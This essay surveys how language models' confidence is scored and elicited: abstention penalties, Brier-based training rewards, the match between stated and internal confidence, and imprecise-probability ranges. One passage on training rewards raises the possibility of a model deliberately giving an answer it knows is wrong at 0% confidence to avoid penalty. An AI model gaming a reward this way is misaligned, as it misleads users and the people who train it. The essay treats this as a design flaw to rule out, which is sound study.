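If a correct answer earns 1 point, the expected score for answering is positive only when the probability of being correct, $p$, is above the threshold, $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The question would include the rule, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam.

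The scheme shows only whether a model acts as if its confidence is above $t$, but repeating the question at different thresholds can measure that confidence without asking the model for a number. An equivalent version awards $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers whenever $t$ is below some cut-off $q$, its score, averaged evenly over all thresholds, is highest when $q$ equals its probability of being right. The score falls with the square of the gap between the two, as the Brier score does.

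The 2026 paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple precaution in which each model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the same responses were graded with a 1-point penalty for errors, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the penalty, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the precaution, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

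*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Its prompt announced payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. It also asked for a confidence figure and included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, so it averaged 0.29 points per answer, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining.

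Zong and colleagues then made GPT-5 mini guess wherever it had abstained, to check whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers. Under the full prompt, which announced the payoffs, it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. When told only that it could say "I don't know", it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. Ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better than announcing the payoffs, withholding 66% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that its decisions to abstain didn't fully reflect. On average across three models, however, the full prompt targeted wrong answers better than this ranking did.

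Developers can also build a proper scoring rule into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. One worry is that a model might give an answer it knows is wrong and report 0% confidence, which earns no penalty. If the two parts have equal weight, though, a model that reports its true probability $p$ expects

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This expected reward is never below the 0 that a deliberate mistake would get, and it rises with $p$, so the model should give its most likely answer. Log loss doesn't guarantee this. If an answer had a 10% chance of being right, its expected reward would be 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23, which is lower than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

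### Matching the model's internal state

A model could do well on all these scores without its words reflecting anything inside it. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a model's wording matches its confidence. They sampled several answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in a claim as the share of samples that didn't contradict it. They then measured how certain the wording sounded, counting "likely", for example, as 55% to 70%. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, with each level of confidence counting equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

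Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on their own sampled answers, adding hedges to match how often the samples agreed, and scores rose to 0.71–0.79. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

This training used no information about which answers were right, so a model that makes the same mistake in every sample learns to express certainty about it. That is sincere by this standard but badly misleading to the user. The training can also produce odd answers. When asked who directed a film, one fine-tuned model replied that it was unlikely to have been a particular person, whose name was presumably just the one it happened to sample.

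Agreement between samples is only one way to define an internal state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared the output distribution with a confidence rating that the model gave separately. They gave 1,000 four-option questions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its output probabilities were too extreme, so they divided the scores by 4.1 before applying softmax. With only two options, for example, this would turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.62.

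Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The separate rating also helped predict abstention, even though it was worse than the output probabilities at identifying right answers. The researchers conclude that the rating and the probabilities each capture part of a richer internal signal. If so, a report can match one part of a model's internal state but not another.

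Whether GPT-4o's abstentions were sensible depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% of questions right and 36.3% wrong. With the option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the option lowers its average score from 0.27 to 0.17 when a wrong answer loses 1 point, but raises it from −0.45 to −0.10 when a wrong answer loses 3.

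To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence pattern to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one. The patterns added no knowledge, and the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

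This is good evidence that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but the signal may not be pure confidence. The researchers found it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where it barely did, so it may also include a general inclination to abstain. Either way, changing this signal could make a model seem more or less humble without changing what it knows.

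### Scoring a range

If a single probability can't show ignorance, we could ask for a lower and an upper probability and reward honest ranges. The Brier score rewards honest single probabilities, and Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended it to ranges in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011). The usual kind of scoring rule gives each report a single number once the outcome is known. Their 2012 theorem shows that no rule of this kind makes honest ranges strictly best.

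*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives a version for credal sets. Suppose Ana thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, while Ben's credal set runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Ben has no reason to misreport only if, under every probability in his set, his range has at least as good an expected score as any other report. His set includes 0.6, the probability Ana uses to work out her own expected score, so she can report Ben's range instead of 0.6 and expect to score at least as well. No scoring rule can therefore give Ben no reason to misreport and also make Ana's honest report strictly best.

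Singh and colleagues also prove that any scoring rule that never gives forecasters a reason to misreport must give every forecast the same score, which makes it useless. Among simpler rules, rewarding narrow probability ranges encourages false precision, and rewarding ranges that contain the right probability encourages everyone to report 0 to 1.

The philosopher James Joyce holds both that beliefs are rational because they are accurate and that rational beliefs can be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the 2012 theorem to argue that he can't keep both views. Miriam Schoenfield published a related impossibility result in 2017. A defender of credal sets can reply that a range should match the evidence, and that accuracy isn't the only thing that makes a belief rational. But that reply gives engineers no score with which to train a model.

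Singh and colleagues' own solution involves the person who will use the forecast. This person announces that they will combine the two ends of the range using weights drawn at random after the report, and then score the result. If the weights were always equal, Ben could report 0.6, or 0.4 to 0.8, and the combined figure would still be 0.6. With random weights, only a report of 0.5 to 0.7 gives the figure Ben would want for every draw.

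The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but Ben has to judge his prospects using the other person's weights, when he may have had a range because no weights seemed justified. The incentive to report his range can also be tiny. With a Brier penalty and weights spread evenly, reporting 0.6 instead would raise Ben's average penalty by only about 0.003. Singh and colleagues leave applying the method to machine learning for future work.

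### Asking language models for ranges

Researchers can check whether models' probability ranges are useful even without a rule that rewards honest ranges. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest probability they considered plausible for each answer and the largest they considered defensible. For a single answer, they measured ignorance by the width of the range. For a list of answers, they subtracted the sum of the lower probabilities from 1, as in Huber's measure, so four answers with lower probabilities of 0.1 each have an ignorance of 0.6.

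The researchers first used an artificial task in which they controlled how much evidence the model had. GPT-5 mini saw examples of words altered by a hidden rule, which moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then shifted the letters' positions by one. They also changed some output letters to lower case at random. More examples should reduce the model's ignorance of the rule, but they can't make the random changes predictable.

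One experiment used 80 examples and raised the chance of each letter being lower case from 0 to 0.5. The model's ordinary stated uncertainty rose steadily, while the measure based on ranges stayed almost flat. A second experiment fixed the chance at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed to match, but its ordinary uncertainty stayed high.

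The ranges therefore separated noise from missing examples, as they should. But the comparison may make ordinary confidence look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers ignored capitalization when marking answers, while a model's confidence might apply to the exact string. For a four-letter word, even the most likely string, all in capitals, has a probability of only $0.75^4$, or 0.32. Low confidence in that string would be correct however many examples the model had been given.

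Yang and colleagues also tested how well each method detected wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one.

| What the model reports | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One probability for its answer | 0.859 | 0.733 |
| Probabilities for its top four answers, using the highest-ranked | 0.873 | 0.765 |
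| Lower and upper probabilities | 0.862 | 0.786 |
| One probability in each of five runs, using the range | 0.880 | 0.747 |

Ranges helped Gemini, and on two other sets of questions too. GPT-5's gain of 0.003 is much smaller than the variation between repeated experiments, and it did slightly better when asked for four ordinary probabilities than when asked for ranges. Part of the benefit may come from listing alternatives, which makes a model consider other answers whether or not it gives ranges.

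These scores test only how answers are ordered, so they don't show that a range of 0.2 to 0.6 has the right limits. A narrow range also doesn't mean that an answer is probably right, since 0.45 to 0.55 is narrower than 0.7 to 1 but gives the answer a lower chance of being right. For some models, stated ranges seem useful as a warning, but the limits a model chooses may depend as much on habits of wording as on its evidence.

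### Four answers at 25% each

Suppose a model is asked whether a minor painter was born in Paris, Lyon, Turin or Milan, and it gives each city 25%. The figures alone don't show whether the model is honestly reporting ignorance, but several checks can help.

We can first test the effect of the answer list by replacing Turin and Milan with a single option, "Italy". If the model really gives each city 25%, Italy should get 50%. If each of the three options gets a third, the model is spreading its probability evenly over whatever list it receives, and we can infer little about Turin from the original 25%.

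The base rate also matters. Suppose the question comes from a reference book in which 40% of the painters born in these cities come from Paris and 20% from each of the others. A model that reports those rates gets an average Brier penalty of 0.72, summed over all four answers, compared with 0.75 for a model that gives each city 25%. The second model has either not learned the rates or not used them. If the question comes from a quiz in which each city is the correct answer equally often, 25% is the base rate, and a model that reports it is calibrated even if it knows nothing about any painter.

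Rewording the question and shuffling the options shows whether the even split is stable. If the model then gives 60% to whichever city is listed first, the original split depended on how the question was presented. We can also remove the options and ask where the painter was born. A model that answers "Lyon" nine times out of ten has a preference that the 25% it gave Lyon doesn't reflect.

New evidence helps distinguish ignorance from known chance. We might add a museum's note that the painter's family lived in Turin throughout the 1840s, when the painter was born. An ignorant model should move most of its probability to Turin. If the question were which city a computer would pick at random, the note should make no difference. A model that doesn't move on the painter question may be ignoring the text or holding its prior too firmly. We should also try an irrelevant sentence that mentions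 Turin, because a model that moves just as far is responding to the city's name rather than to the evidence. As with the resilience test, a large movement is a good sign of ignorance only if the model weighs evidence sensibly.

We can then ask the model for lower and upper probabilities for the painter's birthplace and for the computer's random pick. A range of 5% to 70% for each birthplace and exactly 25% for each random pick would separate ignorance from known odds. Similar ranges for both would suggest that the model's ranges don't reflect its ignorance. We can't tell from one question whether the limits are right, so we would also need to check, over many questions, whether wider ranges go with more mistakes.

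The figures may reflect the model's training rather than its knowledge of the painter. Fine-tuning on examples with evenly spread answers can teach a model to give 25% on unfamiliar questions. Grading also affects whether the model should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, naming any city earns 0.25 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the average is −0.5, so the model should abstain. A model that still answers after being told of the penalty is either more confident than it reports or not taking the penalty into account.

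Supporters of indifference would accept 25% if the model has no evidence favouring any city and the four cities are the right list. They could add that an even split has the smallest worst-case loss. They would have the most trouble with the "Italy" check, because they would have to explain why cities are a better list than countries.

Objective Bayesians would also accept 25% if the model knows only the list, since an even split has the highest entropy. If the model also knows that 40% of such painters come from Paris, but nothing else, they would require 40% for Paris and 20% for each of the other three. They would want to know the prior behind the figures too, because models with different priors can give the same 25% and then learn from new evidence at different speeds.

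Defenders of credal sets would call 25% too definite for a painter the model knows nothing about. They might allow it for placing a bet, as long as the model also reports a wide range. All three camps would accept exactly 25% for the computer's random pick.
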